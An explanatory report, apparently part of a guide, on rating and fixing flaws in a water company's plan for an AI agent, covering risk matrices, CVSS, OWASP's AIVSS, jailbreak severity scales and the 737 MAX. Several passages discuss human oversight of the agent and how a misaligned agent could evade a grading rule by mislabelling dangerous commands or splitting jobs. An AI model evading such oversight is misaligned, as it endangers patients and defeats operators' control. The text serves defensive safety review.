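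The multiplication causes more serious trouble. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* rates severity from "no" to "hazardous", and we can use its scale to compare F2 with a minor nuisance. We assume that an engineer checks the settings against an approved copy every morning, which gives a wrong file a moderately high chance of detection.

| Flaw | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
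| Wrong settings disable the filter and the permission service (F2) | 10 (hazardous) | 2 (remote) | 4 (moderately high chance) | 80 |
| The agent books a repair crew for the wrong hour | 2 (very slight) | 9 (very high) | 7 (slight chance) | 126 |

The team would work on the crew's timetable first, even though F2 could kill a patient while the wrong booking only leaves some people sitting in a van. In the military matrix, the booking error has negligible severity and, at worst, frequent probability, which makes it Medium. A flaw with catastrophic severity and remote probability gets the higher rating of Serious.

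This happens because the ratings are ordinal, which means they show order but not distance. As *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains, a score of 4 is higher than a score of 2 but need not mean twice as much, so multiplying such scores has no clear meaning. The water company could relabel "hazardous" as 20 without changing the order of the severity scale. F2's product would then rise to 160 and overtake the booking error's, though neither flaw had changed.

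Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them, which Carnegie Mellon University mentions as an option, still ranks the booking error (18) above F2 (16). Counting severity twice would put F2 ahead, 26 to 20, but somebody has to choose that weight. The product also looks more precise than it is. Multiplying three whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can give only 120 different results, and the highest are 1,000, 900 and 810.

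*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* called the method "seriously flawed" in 2005, but analysts still use it. For example, hospital staff multiplied the same three ratings in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen pathway*, a study of how tissue samples travel to the laboratory during surgery. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's page, the handbook of the American and German car industry associations replaced the product with a table in which users look up the three ratings together, so that low values for the other two ratings cannot hide a high severity.

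A lookup table can still rank a lesser accident above a worse one. In the military matrix, a marginal accident that happens often is Serious, while a catastrophic one with a less than one-in-a-million chance is Medium. But the people who drew it up chose that ranking openly, and anyone who disagrees can point to the cell. They also set limits that the product lacks. A negligible accident never rates above Medium, and a catastrophic one never rates below Medium unless the designers eliminate the hazard.

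### Rating something that nobody has built

The water company's reviewers have only a route to harm on paper, and the best they can do is ask the engineers which step in it would fail. They can't count last year's failures, as a pump manufacturer can, or prove that a flaw is real by breaking in, as a security tester can.

The military standard MIL-STD-882E addresses part of this problem even for finished software. Under it, analysts may not judge software by severity and probability alone, because the failure rate of a software function is hard to determine and cannot be estimated from past data. They also consider how much control the software has. The design puts the water company's agent at the third of five levels of control, in which a person must complete each hazardous command and there are independent safeguards in case that person fails. At night the agent is closer to the top level,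 in which software controls dangerous equipment and nobody can reliably step in.

For a catastrophic hazard, both levels require thorough safety tests and analysis of the requirements, architecture and design. The top level also requires analysis of the code. If the developers skip work required at the top level, the programme's manager must rate the software's contribution to risk as High, and either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. This rule, which counts missing evidence against the design, transfers well to an AI agent, although reading a trained model's code reveals little about how it will behave.

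Reviewers of a plan should also record consequence, likelihood and confidence separately. A reviewer who does not know how often a fault will occur may write "remote", and a reader will then assume the fault is known to be rare. If the record also shows that confidence is low, the board can see that a trial might change the rating. The Department of the Air Force forbids analysts to leave out a hazard because they cannot quantify it, and requires any assumptions they make to be cautious and justified.

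It also does not let analysts rate an accident as less likely than Occasional if human action is one of the main measures against it, citing human error rates of 0.1% to 10% in safety-critical work. Under that rule, the water company could not lower F3 to Remote just by putting an engineer on call.

Counting the independent safeguards that would remain if an assumption failed is easier than estimating a probability, because reviewers can see the safeguards on the diagram. An appendix to MIL-STD-882E uses this count for software defects that could lead to a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is High if no independent safeguard remains, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain. Reviewers can also use the count for flaws outside software, such as a gap in the rota.

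The count includes only working safeguards that the same fault would not disable. It excludes the log because a log cannot stop a command.

### The ratings of F1, F2 and F3

The reviewers rate each finding over the agent's planned life of ten years. They are sure that all three flaws exist in the plan, so the confidence column shows only how sure they are of the probability.

| Finding | Severity | Probability | Risk level | Confidence | Safeguards left |
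|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: nobody can examine 900 of the 1,200 daily requests | Critical | Frequent | High (2A) | Moderate | One by day |
| F2: the filter and the permission service share one configuration service | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious (1D) | Low | None while F1 is open |
| F3: nobody holds the stop switch at night | Catastrophic | Occasional | High (1C) | Low | None |

F1 leaves 328,500 requests a year unread. If the operators approve them all and one in 100,000 is dangerous enough to make several people seriously ill, there would be about 33 such accidents in ten years, which rates as Frequent. If the true figure were one in a million, there would be about three, and the probability would drop to Probable. The risk level would still be High, so the reviewers can be fairly confident in it even though the one-in-100,000 figure is a guess that might be wrong by a factor of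 ten.

The team rates F1 as critical, not catastrophic, because the operators are on duty by day and can use the stop switch. If an unread approval closes the hospital's main valve, a crew can reach the valve before the tank runs dry. A reviewer might object that dirty water can kill, which would make F1 catastrophic. The level would still be High, so the team needn't spend long on the disagreement.

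F3 removes the protection that kept F1's rating at critical. If one in thirty of the 33 dangerous approvals cuts off the hospital's last supply at night, that would happen about once in ten years, which fits "likely to occur sometime". A patient could die before anyone reopens the valve. This estimate depends on F1, so clearing the approval queue would also make the accident in F3 less likely.

For F2, the reviewers assume that once a year the agent attempts a catastrophic command that both the filter and the permission service should block, such as switching off both of the hospital's pumps at once. Based on the earlier figures, about 0.51% of such commands get past both safeguards, so the chance that at least one gets past both in ten years is roughly 5%, which is rated Remote.

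Suppose an attacker obtains a contractor's account and uses false repair reports to make the agent attempt twenty such commands a year. On average, about one of the 200 attempts in ten years would get through. That would raise the probability from Remote to Occasional and the risk level from Serious to High, with no change to the design. The record for F2 should therefore state that the rating assumes nobody is deliberately causing the dangerous commands. The threat model already gives the company reason to doubt that assumption.

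The count of safeguards supports the higher rating. The shared fault may also disable the stop switch, which would leave only human approval. Approval is unreliable while F1 is open, so F2 is High on that scale. When the matrix and the count disagree, a design reviewer should give the board both ratings and act on the more severe one, because the count doesn't depend on a guess about how often something will happen.

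### From rating to response

The company should decide what to do next largely on the basis of severity, because reviewers can usually judge how bad an accident would be long before they can judge how often it would happen. If a flaw could be catastrophic and leaves no safeguard, the company should stop work on the part of the plan that depends on it. Stopping disrupts little at the design stage, because nobody has to switch anything off. For F3, the company should commit no money to night-time operation until someone can stop the agent at night. F2 belongs in the same group until the company solves F1.

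A catastrophic or critical flaw with one safeguard left calls for a redesign, and so does F1. The company can continue unrelated work, such as the maintenance database, but it should not build the approval screen in the hope that the operators will get faster. Once approval works, F2 also moves into this group.

Flaws rated marginal can usually wait, provided the company fixes them before launch. The contractors' shared account might be rated marginal if the only result were that nobody could tell who had sent a faulty report and a crew lost two days' work. But the account also gives an attacker a way in, and that route needs its own record and a higher rating. The wrongly booked crew is rated negligible, so the company can track the problem and see whether it becomes expensive.

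The rating also determines who has to sign off on the risk. At the Department of the Air Force's test complex, only the commander may accept a High risk, which the commander then reviews every year. Less senior officers accept lower risks and review them every two or three years. Under MIL-STD-882E, a representative of the people exposed must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. At the water company, this rule would give the hospital a say in all three findings. A project manager who doesn't want to explain F3 to the hospital has a reason to argue for a lower rating, so the record should keep the reviewers' original rating beside any later one, with the reason for the change.

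## Severity scales for AI systems, and how reliable ratings are

The military matrix suits a water network, but the company's software suppliers will probably instead send a score out of ten for a software flaw, or a severity level for a way around an AI model's safeguards. The board will see these ratings beside its own for F1, F2 and F3, so it needs to know what they are based on and whether two careful people would give the same ones.

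### CVSS, the scale for software flaws

CVSS gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it and released version 4.0 in November 2023.

To score a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a rater answers a fixed set of questions. Some cover how difficult the attack is, such as whether the attacker can work over the internet, what kind of account they need, and whether another person has to do something first. The rest cover damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and commands are correct) and availability, each rated none, low or high. In version 4.0, the rater rates damage separately for the system with the flaw and for any other systems the attack reaches. The answers produce a score, which counts as Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

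This base score doesn't depend on where the software is installed, so a flaw in a pump controller gets the same score in a garden fountain as in a hospital's water supply. Users can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but the main scale for AI agents starts from the base score.

### AIVSS and the ten agent factors

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, has extended CVSS to AI agents in a scale called AIVSS. Version 0.8 appeared on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The security vendor Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

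In OWASP's view, an agent amplifies ordinary flaws. A flaw that lets an attacker send unauthorised queries to a database is already dangerous in a reporting tool, but it can do much more damage in an agent that can read the results and email them to a competitor. Raters therefore score ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows how the water company's reviewers might score their agent from the plan alone.

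| Factor | What earns a full point | Water company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in a critical system without a person's agreement | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad and powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Plans and acts on instructions in ordinary language | 1 |
| Context | Uses wide-ranging data about its surroundings to decide | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in behaviour, with weak limits | 0.5 |
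| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps a long-term memory | 1 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works within a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 |

The total, F, is 5.0 here. The rater combines it with the CVSS base score, B, in two steps:

uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

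AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

T, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M, the mitigation factor, is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

One of OWASP's worked examples resembles the water company's situation. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water. The base score is 6.9, the factors add up to 7.5, T is 0.97 and M is 1. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.26, which raises the score to 9.2 and the rating from Medium to Critical.

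Another rater could easily get a different result. OWASP gives the agent a full point for self-modification because the agent overrides its safety settings, but the scenario doesn't mention this. It gives another full point for working with other agents, which are actually pumps and similar equipment. A rater who gave zero for both would get 8.6, which is High. The base score is also disputable, because OWASP recorded no damage to any system beyond the one with the flaw, although a whole city lost its water.

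### What the formula does to the ranking

For an agent with the same factors as the treatment plant's and weak mitigations, the formula simplifies to 7.275 + 0.2725 × B, where B is the flaw's base score. Even a trivial flaw with a base score of 0.1 gets 7.3. Every flaw in that agent is therefore rated High or Critical, which is a fair warning about the agent but gives its engineers little help in choosing what to fix first.

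The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. If a rater calls the mitigations strong, the highest possible score is 6.7, so no flaw can rate above Medium, even one that could kill many people. With partial mitigations the maximum is 8.3, and no flaw can be Critical. One judgement about the safeguards can therefore outweigh all the others. OWASP says its designers agreed on the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigations as a provisional value, to be corrected with experience. It also tells raters to assume weak mitigations unless they can demonstrate strong ones.

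OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, and tells users not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical. But its formula adds up ten ordinal ratings and multiplies the result, which is the same mistake as in the risk priority number. Nobody has shown that half a point for opacity represents as much danger as half a point for autonomy. OWASP does treat the difference between two scores as meaningful when they fall in different severity bands, even though disagreement over one factor can be enough to move a score into another band. Its project team is working on a decision tree that would lead raters from their answers to an action.

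The scale is more useful for showing where a design needs to change. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant. The technical flaw has a base score of only 2.1, but the assistant's factors add up to 6.5 and raise the final score to 7.1. Halving the base score would lower the final score only to 6.7, while reducing the factors to 3.0 would lower it to 4.4. OWASP therefore recommends limiting what such an agent can do, for instance by giving it fewer tools or a shorter memory, before putting much effort into the technical flaw.

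### Cyber Jailbreak Severity

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, partly so that developers and governments could discuss them in consistent terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, shortly before, an alleged jailbreak had led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

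The draft has four axes for rating a jailbreak. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth measures how many kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn it into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily they could learn of it. The rater adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

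If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise the computed level is a minimum, which raters may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, because nobody can fix the problem soon or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another one. This rule prevents a developer from arguing down a high total, but the developer can still give low scores on the four axes.

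Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a large capability gain. A model that finds it today gives no gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The severity differs even though the model does the same thing, because attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

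Giving a jailbreak a lower severity rating when other tools can do the same damage makes sense for a developer deciding how urgently to fix it. The low rating is less reassuring for the owner of the system under attack. If ten other tools can do the same damage, the eleventh adds little, but an owner who hasn't repaired the flaw is in more danger than when only one tool existed. The scale therefore doesn't measure how safe the target is.

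The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, proposed a similar scale later in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale has four axes scored from 0 to 3 and that capability gain sets upper and lower limits on the final rating. The Forum stressed that a zero means ordinary security practice should deal with the problem, not that the problem is harmless. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime.

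### Scoring a plan

Reviewers can score most of the ten agent factors before anyone builds the agent, because its tools, memory and permissions are design decisions. Non-determinism is harder to score because the model may not exist yet, so the water company's 0.5 is a guess.

The threat multiplier is misleading at this stage. The agent hasn't been built, so nobody has attacked it, and a rater could call every attack theoretical and use 0.5. For the treatment plant, that would lower the score from 9.2 to 8.1 without making anything safer. OWASP's default of 0.97 is better, since attacks on agents often need only ordinary language and can spread quickly once someone describes them. For mitigations, the reviewers should use 1, because planned safeguards haven't yet been shown to work.

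CVSS has a more basic problem. Its scores depend on what an attacker needs and what the attack damages, but F1 and F3 involve no attacker, so most of its criteria can't be rated for them.

Even when AIVSS can score an attack, two of the company's findings barely change the result. Suppose the false repair report has the same base score as OWASP's treatment plant, 6.9. With the factors as planned, its AIVSS score is 8.4. F1 means operators approve commands unread, so the autonomy factor should rise from 0.5 to 1. F2 means one fault can remove the limits on the agent's tools, so the tools factor should also rise to 1. The new score is 8.7. Both scores are High, and OWASP would tell the company to treat them as equivalent. The company should use AIVSS to compare how much freedom different designs give the agent, and keep the military matrix and the count of remaining safeguards for its findings.

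The reviewers can borrow the jailbreak scale's question about what attackers can already do. In their attack tree, someone could break into the valve chamber for £8,000 or deceive the agent for £3,000, so the agent makes the attack £5,000 cheaper and lets the attacker carry it out remotely. The question doesn't work for accidents, because a careless planner isn't choosing between methods. The other axes are little use in a design review, because reviewers can't say how easily someone could find or use a jailbreak before they know which model the agent will run on.

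The rule that judgement may raise a computed severity level but not lower it works equally well for a design. A reviewer can raise the level to account for something the scale misses, but a project manager who wants a lower level has to challenge the inputs.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

Scales with categories also have defects. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of risk matrices, which are tables that combine frequency and severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Matrices often put very different risks in the same cell, and they can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

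The water company's matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one flaw has a 1% chance of costing $100,000 during the agent's life, and another has a 0.09% chance of costing $9 million. Under the example probabilities in the military standard's appendix, the first flaw is marginal and probable, so the matrix rates it Serious. The second is critical and remote, so it is rated only Medium. But the expected loss (the chance multiplied by the cost) is $1,000 for the first flaw and $8,100 for the second.

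Cox claims that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than choosing at random. Suppose probability and severity are each rated from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. A flaw is High if both values are above 0.5, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise. Suppose also that more severe flaws are less probable, with the two values always adding up to 0.75. A flaw with severity 0.4 then has probability 0.35, so it is Low, with an expected loss of 0.14. A flaw with severity 0.6 has probability 0.15, so it is Medium, but its expected loss is only 0.09. Every Medium flaw in this example has a smaller expected loss than every Low one. Someone who used the matrix to choose between a Medium and a Low flaw would therefore always pick the smaller risk, while a coin toss would pick the larger one half the time.

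Real flaws do not fall so neatly on a line, though severe accidents do tend to be rarer than minor ones. Cox also judges the matrix by expected loss, and a water company may reasonably care more about one disaster than about many small accidents with the same total loss. His calculation also needs figures that reviewers of a plan usually lack. He did not show that teams make better decisions without a matrix. He recommended using one with caution and explaining the judgements built into it. The water company can therefore use the matrix to sort findings roughly, and compare the estimates directly when it has to choose which of two findings to spend money on.

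### Whether raters agree

A well-designed severity table does not help if people put the same flaw in different rows. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common kinds of vulnerability, and the participants answered some of the system's questions inconsistently. In a follow-up survey, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of those gave different severity ratings from before. Differences in training or employer therefore cannot explain all of the inconsistency. Most participants knew that CVSS had defects and still found it useful.

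The study used version 3.1. Version 4.0 replaced a question called Scope, which raters had long found confusing, with the separate ratings for damage to other systems. That change may have improved agreement, but the study did not test it.

AIVSS adds ten judgements to those in CVSS, and disagreement about them changes the final score most when the base score is low. In the online assistant example, a rater who scored three of the factors half a point lower would rate the flaw 5.9 (Medium) instead of 7.1. OWASP gives only one set of scores for each example, so readers can't see how much its own experts would disagree.

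Raters may also have reasons to prefer a particular rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI developers grade the jailbreaks outsiders report, often using private criteria. A flaw given the highest severity at one company "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Developers like to say that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. They may also fear that a written record of a serious risk could help someone sue them for negligence.

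Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that developers listen to testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI (then xAI) what he considered evidence of a very serious jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

Both have been on one side of these disputes, and a researcher who finds a flaw has a reason to call it serious, while the developer has a reason not to. They don't publish both sides' ratings of the same jailbreaks, so readers can't tell how large the disagreements are or who is usually right. Their complaint about private criteria holds whoever is right, because outsiders can't check a rating without knowing what it means.

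### MCAS and the pilots who were expected to respond

A severity rating can be wrong even when experienced people follow an established procedure to make it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

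Aviation engineers classify a failure by its effect, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. US guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), Boeing therefore did not have to do the more rigorous analyses, such as a fault tree, required for hazardous or catastrophic failures. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a single fault could activate it.

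The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would quickly notice the movement, recognise it as a known kind of fault and correct it, and it checked this in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated only the movement of the tail, not the sensor failure that would cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off other alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong with these alarms going off.

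A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had earlier taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and had found the result catastrophic.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser (the horizontal part of the tail) by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The hazard class remained "major". The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the regulator's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not.

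The 737 MAX case shows how an assumption about people can lower a hazard rating, and how engineers may then not be required to do the analysis that might have exposed the assumption. But the rating was only one of many things that went wrong with the 737 MAX, and one case that ended in disaster cannot show how often hazard ratings are wrong.

The water company's rating of F1 depends on a similar assumption. The reviewers called the flaw critical rather than catastrophic because operators on duty during the day could use the stop switch. In a timed test, two rested operators who are told that the agent has closed the wrong valve will probably stop it quickly. A more realistic test would give them a full queue and several pressure alarms at once, and leave them to work out that the agent is the cause.

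### Making ratings more reliable

The simplest precaution is to have two people rate each finding separately before they discuss it. They should compare their answers to each question as well as the final level, since two raters can reach "High" for opposite reasons. If one calls F1 catastrophic and the other calls it critical, the comparison may show that they disagree about whether anyone would reach the stop switch in time.

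A high rate of agreement can be deceptive. Suppose two reviewers rate 20 findings, each calls 16 of them High and 4 Medium, and they agree on 14, or 70%. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on High 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on Medium 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), or 68% altogether. A common measure called Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

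(0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06.

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. These two reviewers agree about how many findings are serious but hardly at all about which ones. With only 20 findings the figure is rough, but it would justify revisiting the definitions.

Written anchors help make ratings more reliable by describing each level in terms that people can check, such as "the hospital has no water for longer than its tank lasts" for catastrophic. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's draft gives a jailbreak the top score for breadth only if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. OWASP's factors also have written definitions, but its treatment plant example still left room for argument about whether pumps count as agents. The company should record how it settles each borderline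 case so that the next reviewer doesn't have to decide it again.

Anchors will not settle a dispute when one side has a stake in the outcome. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed the decision and the company included it in published statistics. On a smaller scale, the water company could allow only its board to overrule the outside reviewers' rating, and could list every such decision in its yearly report to the hospital.

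A rating needs to be updated when the design changes. OWASP calls for a new assessment after any material change to the architecture, much as the review's expiry conditions do. It also wants assessors to look at how the parts interact, because a change that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination. But a material change can be hard to recognize, since an engineer who raises a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 may see it as an adjustment to one number.

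The water company can make such changes harder to miss by writing beside each rating the design values it depends on. For F1, these would include 1,200 requests a day, two operators, and the agent's limit of one valve at a time. An engineer who later lets the agent operate four valves at once would then have to reopen F1, and someone who did not ask for the change should rate it again.

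## Turning findings into a revised implementation plan

The water company's board now has F1, F2 and F3 with their ratings, and perhaps thirty lesser findings. The hospital is no safer until someone changes the plan and checks that the change works.

### From finding to closure

The engineers should first group the findings by cause, because one change may deal with several. F1, the unread log, and the unstaffed stop switch all arose because the engineers assigned work to people without checking how many hours they had. F2 and the stop switch's reliance on the permission service both arose because the engineers counted safeguards as separate without tracing what each one depends on. An engineer who saw only F2 would separate the settings but leave the switch dependent on the permission service. Each finding still keeps its own record, since a change that fixes one flaw in a group may miss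 another.

The company can then answer each finding in one of five ways.

| Decision | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Changes the structure so that the route to harm disappears | Gives the stop switch its own sign-in |
| Mitigate | Makes the harm less likely or less severe | Gives each contractor a separate account |
| Accept | Leaves the design alone, and a named person signs for the risk | Someone bribes both operators on the night of a flood |
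| Defer | Waits for information that doesn't exist yet | Whether operators still read carefully in the eighth hour of a shift |
| Reject | Disputes the finding and gives reasons | A reviewer thought the agent could open a reservoir gate, but nothing connects them |

Decisions to defer or reject a finding need the closest scrutiny, because both leave the plan unchanged. When the company defers a finding, it should record what it is waiting to learn and by which stage it must know. It should send the reasons for any rejection to the reviewer who raised the finding, who can say whether they address it.

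A decision to redesign needs a written requirement that the finished system can be tested against. "Improve oversight at night" is too vague to test. For F3, the company has at most an hour to notice the problem and send a crew. The requirement could be that an alarm sounds within 10 minutes of the hospital losing its supply, and that someone on site stops the agent and calls out a crew within another 20 minutes. That leaves half an hour in reserve.

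Every requirement needs one named owner with the authority and money to meet it. Night cover requires hiring people, so F3 belongs to the head of operations rather than the programmer who wrote the stop switch. The owner decides when the work is ready for its closing test, but someone else, preferably the reviewer who recorded the finding, should decide whether it has passed.

Finally, the company assigns each finding a stage that the project may not pass while the finding is open. OpenAI proposed a similar gate in 2026 that would require developers to have a safety case before continuing a training run. The right stage is the last one at which a repair is still cheap and nobody is in danger. F2 concerns the structure of the safeguards, so it should block their construction. Resolving F1 requires a trial with a working approval screen but no real pumps, so F1 should block the connection to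 the network but not construction, because the company has to build the screen before it can test it.

### The order of preference for changes

MIL-STD-882E, the military standard behind the company's severity matrix, also ranks the kinds of changes engineers can make. For a closure of the hospital's main valve, the ranking might look like this.

1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design. The agent has no connection to the valve, and only people operate it.
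2. Alter the design to make the accident less likely or less severe. The hospital gets a larger tank that lasts twelve hours.
3. Add a safety device. An interlock prevents the valve from closing while the hospital's other supply route is shut.
4. Add a warning device. An alarm sounds when the tank is half empty.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Operators have instructions to check the other route before they approve a closure.

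Measures lower on the list depend more on people doing the right thing every time. A missing connection protects the hospital even when the operator is tired, but an instruction helps only if the operator remembers it. The standard therefore advises against relying on the last group alone when an accident would be catastrophic or critical. The original plan nearly did this, because the hospital's main protection was an operator's approval.

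Project teams tend to start at the bottom of the list, since training is cheap and delays nothing. But the measures at the top aren't always practical. An agent with no access to any valve would be very safe but of little use, and under the standard, cost, schedule and performance limit what engineers can do once they can't eliminate a hazard. Safety devices also introduce faults. After a pipe bursts, an interlock might stop a crew from closing the one valve that would contain the flood. For each finding, the engineers should record why they didn't choose a measure higher on the list.

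### Who may accept the remaining risk

US defence policy reserves decisions to accept larger risks for more senior officials. A programme's manager may accept Low and Medium risks, an executive who oversees several programmes may accept Serious risks, and the service's most senior acquisition official may accept High risks.

The water company should be stricter and not let the project lead accept any of them. The lead will probably be judged on whether the agent launches on time and within budget, and may have moved to another job before an accident happens. The head of operations has to run the network for the agent's ten-year life and answer to the hospital. The lead has also spent months persuading other people that the design works, which makes its flaws harder for the lead to see.

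A reasonable objection to having a senior person sign off on a risk is that the lead understands the design best, and the senior person may sign without understanding it. The lead should therefore write the case for accepting the risk and answer questions about it, while the reviewers explain the finding directly to the person who signs. That person must be free to refuse without proposing a better design.

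The head of operations could sign for Medium and Low risks. Serious and High risks should go to the board, with the hospital's agreement. This also avoids a conflict of interest over F3, because the head of operations owns the night rota and shouldn't decide whether its weaknesses are acceptable. Each signature should apply to one version of the design and lapse on a stated date or when one of the review's expiry conditions occurs.

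### The revised water-network plan

The company decides to redesign all three parts of the plan.

| Finding | Change | Owner | Closing test | Stage it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A grading rule sends about 240 of the 1,200 daily requests to the operators and lets the rest proceed | Chief control engineer | Operators reject planted dangerous requests over full shifts, and reviewers check the grading rule | Connection to working pumps |
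| F2 | The filter and the permission service each get their own configuration service, and the stop switch gets its own sign-in | Software architect | Reviewers trace both safeguards and find no shared dependency. Testers later corrupt each service in turn | Building the safeguards, then connection |
| F3 | Someone on site can use the stop switch at every hour, and stopping the agent returns the valves to a safe setting | Head of operations | An unannounced drill at three in the morning meets the 30-minute limit | Operation at night |

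The two operators can examine 300 requests a day, so 240 requests leave room for 60 more. If one operator is ill, the other can examine only 150, and 90 would go unread. The plan therefore also caps the agent's requests at the number the operators on duty can examine. Jobs above the cap go to the staff who schedule them now.

Night cover is expensive. The company must fill 14 hours a night, or 98 hours a week, which takes three more people working 37 hours each, and probably four once holidays are included. Because of the cost, the board might let the agent work only by day, which would remove the night-time hazard instead of managing it.

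Separate configuration services help with F2 but don't make the safeguards fully independent, because the same engineer could load the wrong file into both. Suppose the change removes nine tenths of the shared faults and lowers their rate from 0.5% to 0.05%. The chance that both safeguards fail on a dangerous command is then

0.0005 + (0.9995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.

That is about one command in 1,700, down from one in 200. The engineers also change the filter to block every command when its list is empty, which takes almost no work.

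### Reviewing the revision

In the revised plan, 960 requests a day go ahead without anyone reading them, and the hospital depends on a grading rule that did not exist when the reviewers examined the first plan. The reviewers have to examine that rule as a new safeguard.

The operators had time to read 25% of the requests under the old plan, and they read 20% under the new one. If the rule chose requests at random, 80% of the dangerous ones would pass unread, slightly worse than the 75% that led to F1. The benefit of the change therefore depends entirely on how well the rule selects the 240 requests that the operators read.

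If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, as guessed earlier, the agent would make about 44 dangerous requests in ten years. If operators catch every dangerous request they read, the risk depends on how many of these the rule wrongly grades as routine.

| Dangerous requests that the rule misses | Accidents in ten years | Probability | Risk level if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (random choice) | 35 | Frequent | High |
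| 10% | 4.4 | Probable | High |
| 1% | 0.44 | Occasional | Serious |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | Remote | Medium |

Testers would need to try about 3,000 dangerous requests, and the rule would have to catch them all, to show by sampling that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. The engineers can avoid this sampling if the rule is a fixed table of equipment and network conditions, because reviewers can then check every entry. Reviewers could not do this for a language model that grades requests by reading them.

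The reviewers then look for ways around the rule. If the rule relies on the agent's description of a job, a misaligned agent can call a dangerous closure "routine flushing", so the rule should use the command itself and readings from the network. It should also add up the effects of related commands, or the agent could split one large job into ten small ones. A closure that is harmless in the afternoon may cut off the hospital at midnight if the hospital's other supply route has since shut, so the rule needs to grade each command again just before the agent carries it out.

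The reviewers ask, among other things, where the table is stored. The engineers have put it on the filter's new configuration service, so one wrong file could both disable the filter and mark every request as routine. The revised plan has therefore recreated F2 with a different pair of safeguards. The reviewers record this as a new finding, and the engineers move the table.

After each change, the company can limit its review to the parts that changed and whatever depends on them. It can stop reviewing when the right person is willing to sign off on the remaining risks. Any later edit to the grading table should reopen F1, because managers who want faster maintenance will keep finding requests that look routine.

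### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

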